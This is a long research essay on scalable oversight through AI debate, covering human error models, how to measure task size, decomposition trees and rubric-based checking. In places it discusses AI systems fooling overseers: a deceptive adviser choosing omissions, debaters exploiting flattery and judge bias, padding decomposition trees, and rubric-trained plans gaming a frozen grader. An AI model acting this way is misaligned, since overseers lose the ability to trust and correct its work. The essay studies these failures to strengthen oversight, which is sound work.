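2. The prover makes claims about this polynomial, and the verifier tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree at no more than ten points. If there are a million points to choose from, a random one exposes a false polynomial at least 99.999% of the time.
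3. At the end, the verifier has to work out the value of the original formula at a random point.

The third step fails if the formula contains a human judgement. In example C, one bit of the question might record whether the patient has suspected cancer. A doctor can judge the case when that bit is 0 or 1, but not when it is 7. One could define a value for 7 by combining the doctor's verdicts on all 2ⁿ possible questions, but the verifier could not collect that many. This is a real loss of power, since for an oracle that gives random answers, IP is smaller than PSPACE with probability one.

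The debate theorem still holds because its proof only gives variables the values 0 and 1. Once the debaters' moves have filled in the variables, the judge has a formula about an ordinary case. If that formula calls 𝒪, the judge asks the person. Debate requires a second AI system and assumes that the two compete as well as possible.

From this, Irving drew the rule of thumb in June 2025 that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. He doesn't precisely define what it means for a result not to relativise, and he would welcome an application that broke the rule, since the methods it excludes are often stronger. The rule applies when the verifier is a person or something similarly messy, and other techniques may work with a stronger verifier. Relativising is also not enough to make a result relevant, because an oracle that everyone can consult represents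 the limits of human intuition but not the limits of what the AI systems can work out.

### Right by definition

Once M and 𝒪 define the right answer, asking whether they get it right is pointless. A theorem that debate reaches the correct verdict means only that it reaches the verdict M would have reached, though this is still informative. Similarly, the full count of the ballots settles an election by law. An audit of a few hundred ballots can agree with that count or miss an error in it, but even a perfect audit doesn't show that the voting rules were fair.

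Suppose 𝒪 is a panel of leading physicists in 1880, and the question is whether light travels through an aether. M outputs yes, so a debater who argues for the aether counts as honest and wins, and the theorem holds.

The doubt is therefore about whether M and 𝒪 were chosen well, which people can partly test. They can plant known errors in some papers and count how many the panel finds, try to persuade the panel of both sides of the same question, or give it two weeks instead of two days and see how often it changes its mind. These tests can reveal a bad reference, but a bad one could still pass all three, as the physicists of 1880 might well have done.

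### When people are wrong in the same way

Some human error is random, and M can reduce it by querying more people. If each verdict has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of eleven is wrong only about 1% of the time. But if all eleven share a misconception, the majority is wrong every time. M therefore gives a safe answer only if it somehow avoids the questions that people systematically get wrong, which, as Irving puts it, is a lot to ask.

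He proposes the weaker assumption that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, where questions are drawn from a probability distribution μ and nobody knows which answers are wrong. An extra rule in the debate then lets Bob, who argues against the claim, choose a classifier R that rejects at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ. Bob may replace the human answer to any rejected question with whatever he likes.

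If the human errors fit within that allowance, Bob can reject exactly those questions and correct the answers, so the errors can't let a false claim survive. But he can also replace correct answers. With unlimited computing power, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. With realistic limits, Bob can use only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently, and Irving is less sure what the protocol then guarantees.

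Suppose μ picks each of the 300 papers with equal probability and ε is 5%, so Bob can reverse 15 verdicts. If 180 papers support the claim, at least 165 supporting verdicts remain and Alice still wins. If 160 support it, Bob can reduce the number to 145 and Alice loses, even though the claim was true.

Irving points out that this depends heavily on μ, which could represent the questions people normally get or the questions that trained debaters bring to them. People who are nearly always right about ordinary questions might be wrong about most of the strange ones that a debater learns to ask. Measuring Bob's allowance on ordinary questions causes another problem. If μ covers a million papers, a 5% allowance lets Bob reject 50,000 of them, so he can reject all 300 that matter and defeat any claim about them. Wei Dai raised a similar worry in a comment on the post, using questions about whether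 a computer program ever stops. The oracle answers relevant to one program are such a tiny share of the total that Bob could rewrite them all.

Using the questions from actual debates avoids this, and developers can find those questions by watching the trained systems. But they then have to assume that people are reliable on unfamiliar questions, which is harder to believe.

The classifier is also too large to write down, since it needs an entry for every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate starts and calling it Cliff. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he rejects a particular question, and he returns to his saved state after each one, so he can't adapt his answers to earlier questions. Drawing questions from μ shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff has to have thought through the whole subject in advance. Building him up gradually during the debate might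 help, but different branches can lead to the same question, and Irving doesn't know how to keep the answers consistent.

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no true answers to compare with. Irving replied that a larger team with more expertise and more time can sometimes give better answers, if we know μ. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". This method finds the largest error rate the work can tolerate, but people's actual error rate may be higher.

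Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that the model of human error was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or flattered. Tiredness mostly produces scattered errors, which M can average out, but flattery pushes verdicts in the direction the flatterer wants. The model can treat each flattering way of phrasing a question as a separate question. But then the share of questions that people get wrong depends on what the debaters have learned to say, so a value of ε measured before training may be far too low afterwards.

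## Measuring the size of an instance

Theorems about oversight usually describe how the number of human judgements grows with the size of the instance. Such a description is uninformative for a single task or any finite set of tasks, because a program could store all the answers. For example, there are only finitely many papers of up to 100,000 characters, so some possible program contains a table with the right verdict on every one of them and needs no human judgements. Nobody could write this program, but the standard definition of efficiency requires only that such a program exists.

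Treating human judgement as a black box rules out the table, because the protocol must then work whatever the judges think, and no single table is right for every set of judges. But with finitely many papers, there is still a maximum number of questions that the reference procedure ever asks, and a protocol could ask them all. That maximum may be huge, but it is a constant, and asymptotic bounds ignore constants. "Efficient" therefore has a meaning only after we specify a family of instances with no largest member and a number n that orders them.

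### What grows in each example

In example A, let m be the number of claims in the paper. For each m, the family contains every submission that consists of a brief, a paper with m claims, and the code. The definition also needs caps, say 1,000 words, 200 lines of code and 20 cited papers per claim, so that m limits everything else that could grow. Suppose the reference procedure is to judge each claim once and then check each pair of claims for contradictions. This takes m + m(m − 1)/2 judgements, which is 210 for 20 claims and 820 for 40, so doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the number of judgements.

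The agent's log doesn't fit within these caps. An agent may run 400 subgroup analyses and write a paper that reports only one striking claim, and a checker who wants to rule out selective reporting has to consider all 400. The simplest remedy is to let m count every analysis the agent ran as well as every claim it reported.

In example B, both the list K of rival experiments and the stock of earlier results that the advice has to take into account could grow. Indexing instances by the length of K gives a simple family, because each extra rival adds one comparison. But a single comparison can take a good researcher weeks if it depends on a decade of conflicting results. It may also depend on something the AI system has learned and the team hasn't, which neither the length of K nor the number of earlier results measures.

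In example C, the rule can stay one page long while the waiting list grows from thirty patients to thirty thousand, but the longer list does not necessarily require more judgements. A rule that uses five yes-or-no facts about each patient can distinguish only 2⁵ = 32 kinds of patient, while one that uses twenty can distinguish more than a million. Each extra fact adds a line to the rule and doubles the number of kinds, so the number of steps needed to judge every kind grows exponentially with the length of the rule. Even judging every kind may not reveal that a rule is unacceptable, because the fault may be that it ignores a fact, such as whether the patient is able to travel.

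### What to attach and what to look up

If the social-science paper cites 300 others of 10,000 words each, attaching them all adds three million words to the instance. Alternatively, we can leave them in a database and count each lookup as a query to an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses oracles in this broader sense, to represent either human judgement or an external source such as the web.

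In example A, the instance should include the agent's log along with the paper and the code, since the AI system could otherwise change the log during the debate. Long sources that existed before the request can stay outside the instance and be queried through an oracle. The protocol then needs a dated copy of them, because web pages change and an oracle has to give the same answer each time it gets the same query.

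We should count lookups and human judgements separately, because a lookup may cost a fraction of a cent, while an expert's verdict may take an hour of work. Another reason is that turning logic into arithmetic, which failed for human judgement, can work for a database, because one can use its entries to calculate the values at points other than 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues have a protocol that needs only one query to an oracle with this structure, provided that the AI system's computing power is limited.

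Background knowledge is part of the judgement oracle 𝒪. In example B, a panel that knows the team's instrument is unreliable is a different oracle from a panel of outsiders, and the two might define different right answers. Stating in the request that the instrument is unreliable makes the instance slightly longer, but the verdict then depends less on who the judges are.

### Comparing the units

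One can measure the size of an instance, or the effort needed to check it, in bits of text, human judgements, hours of skilled work, or the width q and depth d of the decomposition tree. The same checking schemes can rank differently depending on the unit. The table compares four ways to check the paper, using invented but plausible times.

| Scheme | Human judgements | Human hours | Steps in the full tree |
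|---|---|---|---|
| Five experts spend two days each on the paper | 5 | 80 | No tree |
| People check 20 cited papers in full, at 8 hours each | 20 | 160 | Not explored |
| People check 400 short passages, at 6 minutes each | 400 | 40 | Not explored |
| AI systems work through a tree with q = 99 and d = 3, and a person checks one leaf | 1 | 0.1 | 970,299 |

Checking 400 passages takes the most judgements but only half as many hours as the expert panel. The last scheme is based on a remark by Li and colleagues that an earlier debate protocol can reduce the number of human queries to one, although its running time remains proportional to q^d. At one cent per step, the tree in the table costs about $9,700. Adding two levels gives it 9.5 billion leaves and raises the cost to about $95 million, but the protocol still needs only one human judgement.

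A count of judgements also does not measure how much each person has to read. In the formal definition that Li and colleagues use, every sub-claim is a string of n bits, like the original instance. A leaf could therefore be as long as the whole submission, so a useful efficiency claim needs a separate limit on the length of a leaf.

Human and machine work can be compared by what they cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an attempt by METR, an AI evaluation organisation in Berkeley, to find the budget at which people and AI agents achieve the same improvement. METR tested this on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. It estimated that a 1% speed-up takes roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, and stressed that the figure was very uncertain. A price also doesn't show whether people are available. At the same hourly rate of $150, the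 expert panel costs $12,000, but having the money doesn't help if the five experts have no time.

### Padding

Text is the easiest unit to inflate. Suppose that a paper with m claims takes m judgements and is capped at 1,000 words per claim. If the agent writes up to the cap, judgements grow in proportion to the text. If the cap is removed and the agent writes 1,000 × m words per claim, a paper with 20 claims grows from 20,000 words to 400,000, and one with 40 claims grows from 40,000 to 1.6 million. Doubling the number of judgements now quadruples the text, so checking is sublinear in the length of the text (it grows as the square root), even though people do exactly as much work as before.

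Length can vary enormously even when no one intends to mislead. Zvi's newsletter *AI #196* reports that Anthropic used its model Claude to shorten a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable text to 76,000. Someone who read 7,600 lines would have covered 10% of the short version or 0.04% of the long one.

An AI system can also pad a decomposition tree by splitting a claim into ten parts where two would do, which makes the full tree larger and the share of it that people check smaller. A fair comparison should use the reference procedure that takes the least work among those people would accept, rather than whatever tree the system produced.

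### Why the tree has to be shallow

A full tree has q^d leaves. If q is fixed and d is at most a constant times log n, the number of leaves is at most a fixed power of n. For example, if q is 10, a depth of log₁₀ n gives n leaves, and twice that depth gives n². When n is 10,000, four levels give 10,000 leaves and eight give 100 million. If the depth were the square root of n instead, there would be 100 levels and 10¹⁰⁰ leaves.

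The reference procedure may take only polynomially many steps, so it can visit a tree in full only if the tree's depth is O(log n), meaning at most proportional to log n. Li and colleagues call this the standard setting. The 2018 debate theorem allows much deeper trees because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

The tree's width also matters. If every claim splits into n parts, a tree with log n levels has n^(log n) leaves, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. The number of leaves in a tree this wide stays polynomial in n only if the number of levels is fixed.

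### Human time as a measure of size

Hours of skilled work seem to be a usable measure of any task's size, whatever its format. The best-known measurements of this kind are METR's. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Length means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI system takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. For each agent, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.

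The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded it to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. These long tasks matter most for oversight, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the other 26.

The results are correspondingly uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR later warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With the new suite and a slightly different set of models, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

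*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 12 hours could become 5 or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the times by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, but it does change the measured size of a particular task.

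METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

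METR's earlier suites exclude most work of this kind because a program has to be able to score each attempt. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the 2025 paper's acknowledgement that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgements. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work holistically. An hour of one kind of work may also be much harder for an AI system than an hour of another. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's estimates for October 2026, which put success at 46% on two-to-four-hour assignments and 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones. Across kinds of work, the estimates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models.

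It is often unclear when a fuzzy task is finished. A coding task ends when the tests pass, but deciding whether the appointment rule is acceptable might take a manager ten minutes or a public consultation six months. Another problem is that METR measures how long a task takes to do, whereas oversight depends on how long the result takes to judge.

METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share them. By that standard, checking 300 cited papers is as long a task as checking one. This is reasonable for measuring what an AI agent can do, but the human effort that oversight might save is 300 times as great for 300 papers as for one.

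### Bounds without asymptotics

An analysis can state a bound for a particular size instead of an asymptotic one. Suppose a submission has 300 entries, and the people checking it want to catch any submission in which at least 10% of the entries are false. If they check 29 entries at random, they have at least a 95% chance of finding a false one in such a submission, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. At 15 minutes per entry, this takes just over seven hours. The bound has no hidden constants, so readers can compare it directly with the expert panel's 80 hours.

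The other option is to keep several numbers in the bound instead of merging them into n. In the sampling example, the number of checks depends mainly on ε, the smallest share of false entries that people want to detect. About 3/ε checks are enough for 95% confidence, whether there are 300 entries or 3,000. If ε is 1%, people need 299 checks.

Chen and colleagues use separate symbols for the length of the input, the number of oracle queries in the original computation, the number of levels at which queries depend on earlier answers, and the share of answers that can change without affecting the output. They also give the verifier's running time and its number of oracle queries separately. In one of their results, the number of queries in the original computation affects the verifier's running time but changes the verifier's number of queries only by logarithmic factors.

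In example C, let f be the number of facts the rule uses and p the number of patients. People can judge all 2^f kinds of patient, and a program can then sort the p patients into those kinds. With five facts and 30,000 patients, this takes 32 human judgements and 30,000 quick machine steps. The number of human judgements grows exponentially with f, but it remains manageable as long as the rule uses few facts.

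### Worst cases and averages

An efficiency claim can hold for every instance or only on average. The protocol of Li and colleagues has a worst-case guarantee, so Bob has at least the stated chance of exposing any false claim Alice makes. The earlier prover-estimator debate has an average-case guarantee over a distribution of inputs, so dishonest answers to a small fraction of questions remain possible.

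An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. In METR's data on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again could help only with the last group. Similarly, if a protocol has a 95% chance of catching each bad paper, two independent runs will miss only one in 400. But if it always catches the same 95% of bad papers and misses the rest, a second run won't catch any more.

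The AI system can also influence the average, because each instance contains its reply. If it learns which false claims people tend to miss, it can make more of them. A safer guarantee averages only over the requests. It might state that for 99% of the team's usual requests, the protocol will catch an unacceptable reply with 95% probability, whatever the system writes. That may be enough for example B if a bad recommendation wastes only one experiment. In example C, the clinic applies one rule to thousands of patients, and the protocol's good average on other clinics' rules does not help them.

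## Breaking a claim into parts a person can check

Debate relies on AI systems to split a large claim into smaller ones that a person can judge. Li and colleagues define the conditions a split must satisfy.

Their one-step aggregator is an algorithm, M_D, that takes a claim x, a list of q sub-claims y₁, …, y_q, and a list of q answers z₁, …, z_q, each 0 or 1. It either accepts or rejects the split of x into those sub-claims. If it accepts, it turns the answers into an answer for x. Writing L(x) for the correct answer to x, every accepted split must meet this validity condition:

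if zᵢ = L(yᵢ) for every i, then M_D(x, y, z) = L(x).

In words, correct answers to the parts must yield the correct answer to the whole. The condition does not cover wrong answers to the parts, whose effect depends on how sensitive the aggregator is to them.

A decomposition tree repeats this step for d levels. The original claim is the root, and the judgement oracle can answer each leaf in one call. Alice builds the tree as the debate proceeds, and she loses immediately if the aggregator rejects a split she proposes.

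The definition also requires every claim in the tree to be an instance of the same problem L. "Is this recommendation acceptable?" is too narrow for L, because a leaf about the budget is not a recommendation. L has to be something like "Is this claim correct?", where each claim includes the request, the reply and the evidence as needed.

### When the aggregator is itself a judgement

The aggregator in the prime-counting debate adds the counts for the two halves of a range, which nobody can dispute. Fuzzy tasks rarely have such an indisputable aggregator. For example, Li and colleagues apply their majority vote over published papers to the claim that a statistical modelling assumption is justified. The vote is valid only if the claim is true exactly when more than half of the papers support it.

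Suppose 60 of 99 papers support the assumption, but 45 of those 60 reuse one survey from one country. An expert could accept that every paper is sound and still think the vote is weak evidence about other countries. Or suppose only 12 of the 99 papers tested the assumption and all 12 support it. The vote would then be no, even though all the evidence supports the assumption. One could count only papers that tested the assumption on independent data, but that rule relies on another judgement about what good evidence is.

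The AND aggregator, which returns yes only if every sub-claim is true, has a similar problem. People can easily check that the sub-claims together would establish the main claim, but the validity condition also requires the main claim to be false if any sub-claim is false. Since the people who approve a split don't yet know which sub-claims are true, they need sub-claims that are each necessary and together sufficient for the main claim. Ordinary arguments seldom have this structure. For example, a paper may report three separate checks of its main result, and the result may still be true even if the agent did one of them incorrectly.

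Li and colleagues require the validity condition to be easy for people to verify, and they let the aggregator reject splits that are correct but hard to verify. This keeps the theorem true, but on a fuzzy task the aggregator might accept very few splits.

A legal contract is an easier case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it as their motivating example because every passage has to be right, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. They want to train an AI system on whole contracts while showing a human rater only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. People may disagree about a passage, but few would dispute that one seriously wrong passage spoils the contract. The formal model is also more orderly than research advice, because it treats the work as a transcript of steps, each of which depends on a known set of earlier entries. If every step is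 right, the last one is too. Even in a contract, though, a passage is right only if it is consistent with the other passages. For example, clause 3 might define delivery as the day the goods leave the warehouse, while clause 40 assumes it means the day they arrive.

An experiment by Ought (2020), a research non-profit, gives some evidence on how well people check the step from parts to whole. It tested an early version of factored cognition, the idea that people who each see a small piece of a problem can solve it together. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges saw one step at a time, without the others. At the top step, they estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims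 were true, which is close to asking whether the split is valid. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

Ought analysed 49 trees with 2,722 judgements. With two-level trees, 69% of the claims were classified correctly, compared with 65% with one-level trees and 55% with the claims alone. These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, and other reasonable rules gave only 55% to 67% for two-level trees. Under one of the looser rules, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing.

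One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The sub-claims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, which together seem enough to support the claim. The second expert couldn't point out that the excitement wasn't about the politics, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review stated this.

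### Tests for a leaf

The validity condition doesn't guarantee that a split is useful. Alice could offer x as its own single sub-claim, with an aggregator that copies the answer, and the condition would hold perfectly. A leaf should therefore pass some further tests:

1. A person can judge it from the material attached to it, without the rest of the submission.
2. It fits a stated length and time, such as 300 words and 15 minutes.
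3. An equally qualified person, or the same person a month later, gives the same answer.
4. It doesn't restate the claim at the root.
5. Its wording doesn't let a known bias decide the answer.

Repeatability is easy to measure, but experts can do badly on it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsy twice. When the diagnosis was atypia (abnormal cells), they agreed with themselves only 53% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question as well as polling several people.

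A repeatable answer can still be wrong. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an AI editor split grading rubrics into small criteria and clarified the wording without using human verdicts. AI judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. Anyone who rewrites leaves to make the answers more consistent should also compare a sample of those answers with expert judgement.

Restatements can be hard to spot because they often look like ordinary checklist items. For example, "The recommendation has no overlooked flaws" is short and has a yes-or-no answer, but a judge would have to evaluate the entire recommendation to check it.

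The judges in the film-review experiment had a bias towards thinking that claims were true. For most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even when an expert had written the claim to be false. This bias helps Alice if yes always favours her. One remedy is to show half the judges "the control group is suitable" and the other half "the control group is unsuitable". If 70% of each half say yes, the wording has a large effect and the leaf needs more work.

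### Ten leaves for example B

Suppose the team's first survey found that students who used a study app got better marks. The AI system recommends repeating the survey with 400 students, including a control group who don't use the app. The claim to check is that this recommendation is acceptable and no worse than the listed alternatives. The table splits this claim into ten leaves.

| Leaf | Kind | What the judge needs |
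|---|---|---|
| The costs add up to no more than the remaining budget | Checkable fact | Prices and budget |
| The first survey had no control group | Checkable fact | Its description of methods |
| The sample-size formula gives 400 students | Checkable fact | The formula and its inputs |
| In the pilot, students who took the questionnaire twice had scores that correlated at 0.8 or more | Checkable fact | Pilot data |
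| The control group is similar enough to the app users for a fair comparison | Expert judgement | Ages, courses and earlier marks |
| If the app does nothing and keener students simply choose it, the new survey can reveal this | Expert judgement | Design and analysis plan |
| If the two groups' marks don't differ, the team should stop work on the app | Expert judgement | The team's current plans |
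| The experiment is at least as good a use of the money as this rival (one leaf per rival) | Expert judgement | Both proposals |
| There is at least a 30% chance that the groups' marks won't differ | Forecast | Results of similar studies |
| At least 400 students will finish the survey by the end of term | Forecast | Past response rates |

The checkable facts are the easiest to oversee, and a program could check some of them. For the forecasts, the team again has to treat a panel's view, based on today's information, as the right answer, but it can record the forecasts and find out over many requests whether its judges are overconfident.

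Two of the leaves replace a larger one, which claimed that the experiment has at least a 30% chance of changing the team's plans. That claim comes close to restating the root. It is true if the team should stop work on the app when the marks don't differ, would actually do so, and has at least a 30% chance of seeing that result. It can also be true when these conditions don't all hold, since some other surprise could change the plans. Combining all the leaves with AND would therefore reject some good recommendations.

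The obvious alternative is a weighted score. *Autorubric* (2026) describes how ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research, does this. Experienced researchers wrote 931 yes-or-no criteria, a median of 14 per question, and gave each a weight wᵢ from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding). If cᵢ is 1 when a reply meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, the score is

Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

With ten equally weighted leaves and a pass mark of 80%, a recommendation that costs twice the budget would pass if it satisfied the other nine leaves. It makes more sense to reject anything over budget and use the weighted score for the leaves that can compensate for one another. The team still has to choose the weights and the pass mark, and those choices partly determine what counts as acceptable.

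### Rubrics that researchers have tested

The most detailed published trees come from *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning research. The designers wrote a tree of requirements for each of 20 papers, working with one of the paper's original authors. The trees have 8,316 leaves in total, from 69 to 1,963 per paper. The designers kept splitting requirements until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could judge each leaf in under 15 minutes. Writing each tree took several weeks, and grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours.

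Starace and colleagues treat a requirement as fulfilled if an attempt satisfies everything below it in the tree, but they score partial success with a weighted average. The two rules agree on a perfect attempt but can differ on any other. An attempt that scores 55% has not replicated the paper, and the score doesn't show whether it missed a minor setting or the central result. Starace and colleagues also acknowledge that other trees for the same papers would be just as valid, so part of any score depends on choices made by whoever wrote the tree.

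In a test on five papers, an AI judge agreed with human graders on about 83% of leaves. It cost $66 per paper, compared with an estimated $1,200 for an expert. But grading only some kinds of leaf can give misleading scores. When OpenAI's o1 model was graded only on whether its code looked right, without running it, its scores had a correlation of just 0.48 with its scores on the full trees.

HealthBench applies rubrics to medical advice. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed 60,896 judgements in which physicians decided whether a reply met a given criterion, covering 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and HealthBench's own measure of agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%.

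Unclear criteria and unusually strict physicians explain little of the disagreement. The choice of criterion explained 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, and differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Most of the variation was specific to the particular combination of conversation, reply and criterion. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on borderline ones.

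Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. This suggests attaching more facts to a leaf before rewriting it, although the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation. The data don't measure how often physicians would contradict themselves, because none of them judged the same case twice. And 94% of cases had only two judges, so a split usually had no majority.

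Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test to example B in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They had a language model read published papers and extract from each one a research goal and a list of things any good plan for it must contain. Another model cut each list from 15 items to 10. They then trained a model to write plans, with a frozen copy of the original model as the grader. An item counted as satisfied only if the plan met it and the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines. One guideline forbids overlooked flaws, so the grader still had to do some of the open-ended judging that the list was supposed to replace.

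Twenty-five experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 machine-learning goals. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, and rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. The rubric result is encouraging, but an AND aggregator also needs the items to be sufficient together, and a list of necessary items may not be. Agreement on individual plans between a jury of three AI models and the human consensus was also weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts tended to accept an item even if the plan addressed it imperfectly.

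### Omissions

A rubric can leave out something important even if every item on it is good. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) distinguishes criteria nobody thought of from criteria somebody thought of but dropped to keep the list short. On four tasks about company mergers and acquisitions, AI systems had already found many of the criteria missing from the final short rubric. The sample is tiny, and an AI model decided which criteria matched. In general, though, a rubric with fewer criteria takes less time to check but covers less.

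Splitting the AI system's answer into claims makes this worse, because omissions produce no claims to check. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared AI judges that split an answer into claims with judges that applied one detailed rubric to the whole answer. On one set of questions, whole-answer judging was 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate, mostly because it did better on answers that the reference only partly supported. On another set, splitting did at least as well, mainly because it did better on unsupported answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, suggests that fine splitting can fragment the reasoning about whether an answer is complete, which may explain results like the first.

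Omissions are especially dangerous for oversight because an AI system can choose what to leave out, as the deceptive adviser does in the exploitable search example. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob can show that Alice's split is too sensitive, or pick one of her sub-claims, but he can't add one that she left out. The safeguard against omissions is the validity condition, so people have to notice from the list itself that something is missing, and the judges in the film-review experiment were bad at this.

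Some rubrics give omissions their own items. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for long expert reports, has 66 items on whether a report covers what it should and 35 on the quality of what it contains. *Rubricon* (2026) looks for requirements in the task prompt that the current rubric doesn't fully enforce, and adds them as yes-or-no criteria. This works for written requirements, but not for unwritten rules such as the one against selective subgroup analysis in example A.

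Debate would handle omissions better if Bob could name a missing consideration and a person then judged whether it is serious. This takes one short judgement, and it would have let the second expert explain the gap in the claim about the Chinese ban. It works only if Bob thinks of the omission and has a reason to mention it.

Developers can look for missing leaves by having a panel read some of the submitted papers in full. If every leaf passes and the panel still rejects the paper, a leaf is missing, a judge got one wrong, or the aggregator combined the answers incorrectly. Developers can also plant a fault in a paper, such as unreported subgroup analyses, and see whether the answer to any leaf changes.

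### Qualities of the whole

Clarity, coherence and good proportion are qualities of a whole piece of work, and they can suffer when a rubric covers them poorly. In the planning experiment, the experts found the trained model's plans more thorough, but preferred them on clarity in only 43.7% of comparisons and on feasibility in only 36.4%. Each extra control or robustness check could help satisfy a rubric item while making the whole plan harder to carry out. Training on the rubrics also made plans much longer in early runs, so Goel and colleagues had to cap them at 750 words.

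The grader failed to detect the loss of feasibility. As training went on, the frozen copy of the original model rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while a stronger model rated them as less efficient. A warning sign of this kind of failure is that leaf scores keep rising while independent readers of the whole work see no improvement.

Splitting a quality into parts doesn't necessarily capture it. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), GPT-4o's agreement with human raters on one task, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.536 with a single overall rubric and 0.167 with separate criteria. The method of combining the separate scores may have caused part of the drop, so this doesn't prove that the criteria themselves were bad.

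In example B, the simplest solution is a leaf about the whole reply. A person can read 750 words in a few minutes and judge whether a graduate student could follow the plan. The paper in example A is too long for this, but people can compare pairs of sections, such as the stated method and the reported results. Example C also needs comparisons, because a rule might give every kind of patient a defensible place in the queue and still be unfair by putting one kind ahead of another for no good reason. With 32 kinds of patient, there are 496 pairs to compare.

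### Leaves that need the rest of the document

A short quotation can be accurate but misleading. In the film-review experiment, one false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". These words fit teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered through the review, including a mention that one character had graduated from college. Ought found several cases like this, in which a quotation made a claim look likely, the full text made it very unlikely, and no 200-character quotation could correct the impression. In other cases, a whole paragraph conveyed that a film was good, although no single sentence did.

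PaperBench avoids the problem by giving the AI judge the entire paper with every leaf. A machine can read the paper quickly, but the 15-minute limit per leaf for human experts assumes that they already know it. If an expert needs three hours to get to know the paper, checking five leaves takes four and a quarter hours, not an hour and a quarter.

Developers can find leaves of this kind by showing some judges only the extract and others the full document, then asking them all about the same leaf. If the answers differ, the leaf needs more context, and both debaters should be able to attach passages up to a fixed length. Sometimes the missing context is a single number. In example C, a doctor may be asked whether a patient with a painful knee can reasonably wait six weeks. The answer could be yes if patients with suspected cancer have taken all the earlier appointments, and no if half of those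 appointments are still free.

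## Checking whether a few wrong parts change the verdict

Even with good leaves, Bob has to choose which sub-claim to challenge. If he picks a true one, the person at the end confirms it and a false claim survives. The 2018 debate theorem assumes that he can always find a false sub-claim. A real AI system may be confident that an argument contains an error but unable to find it.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

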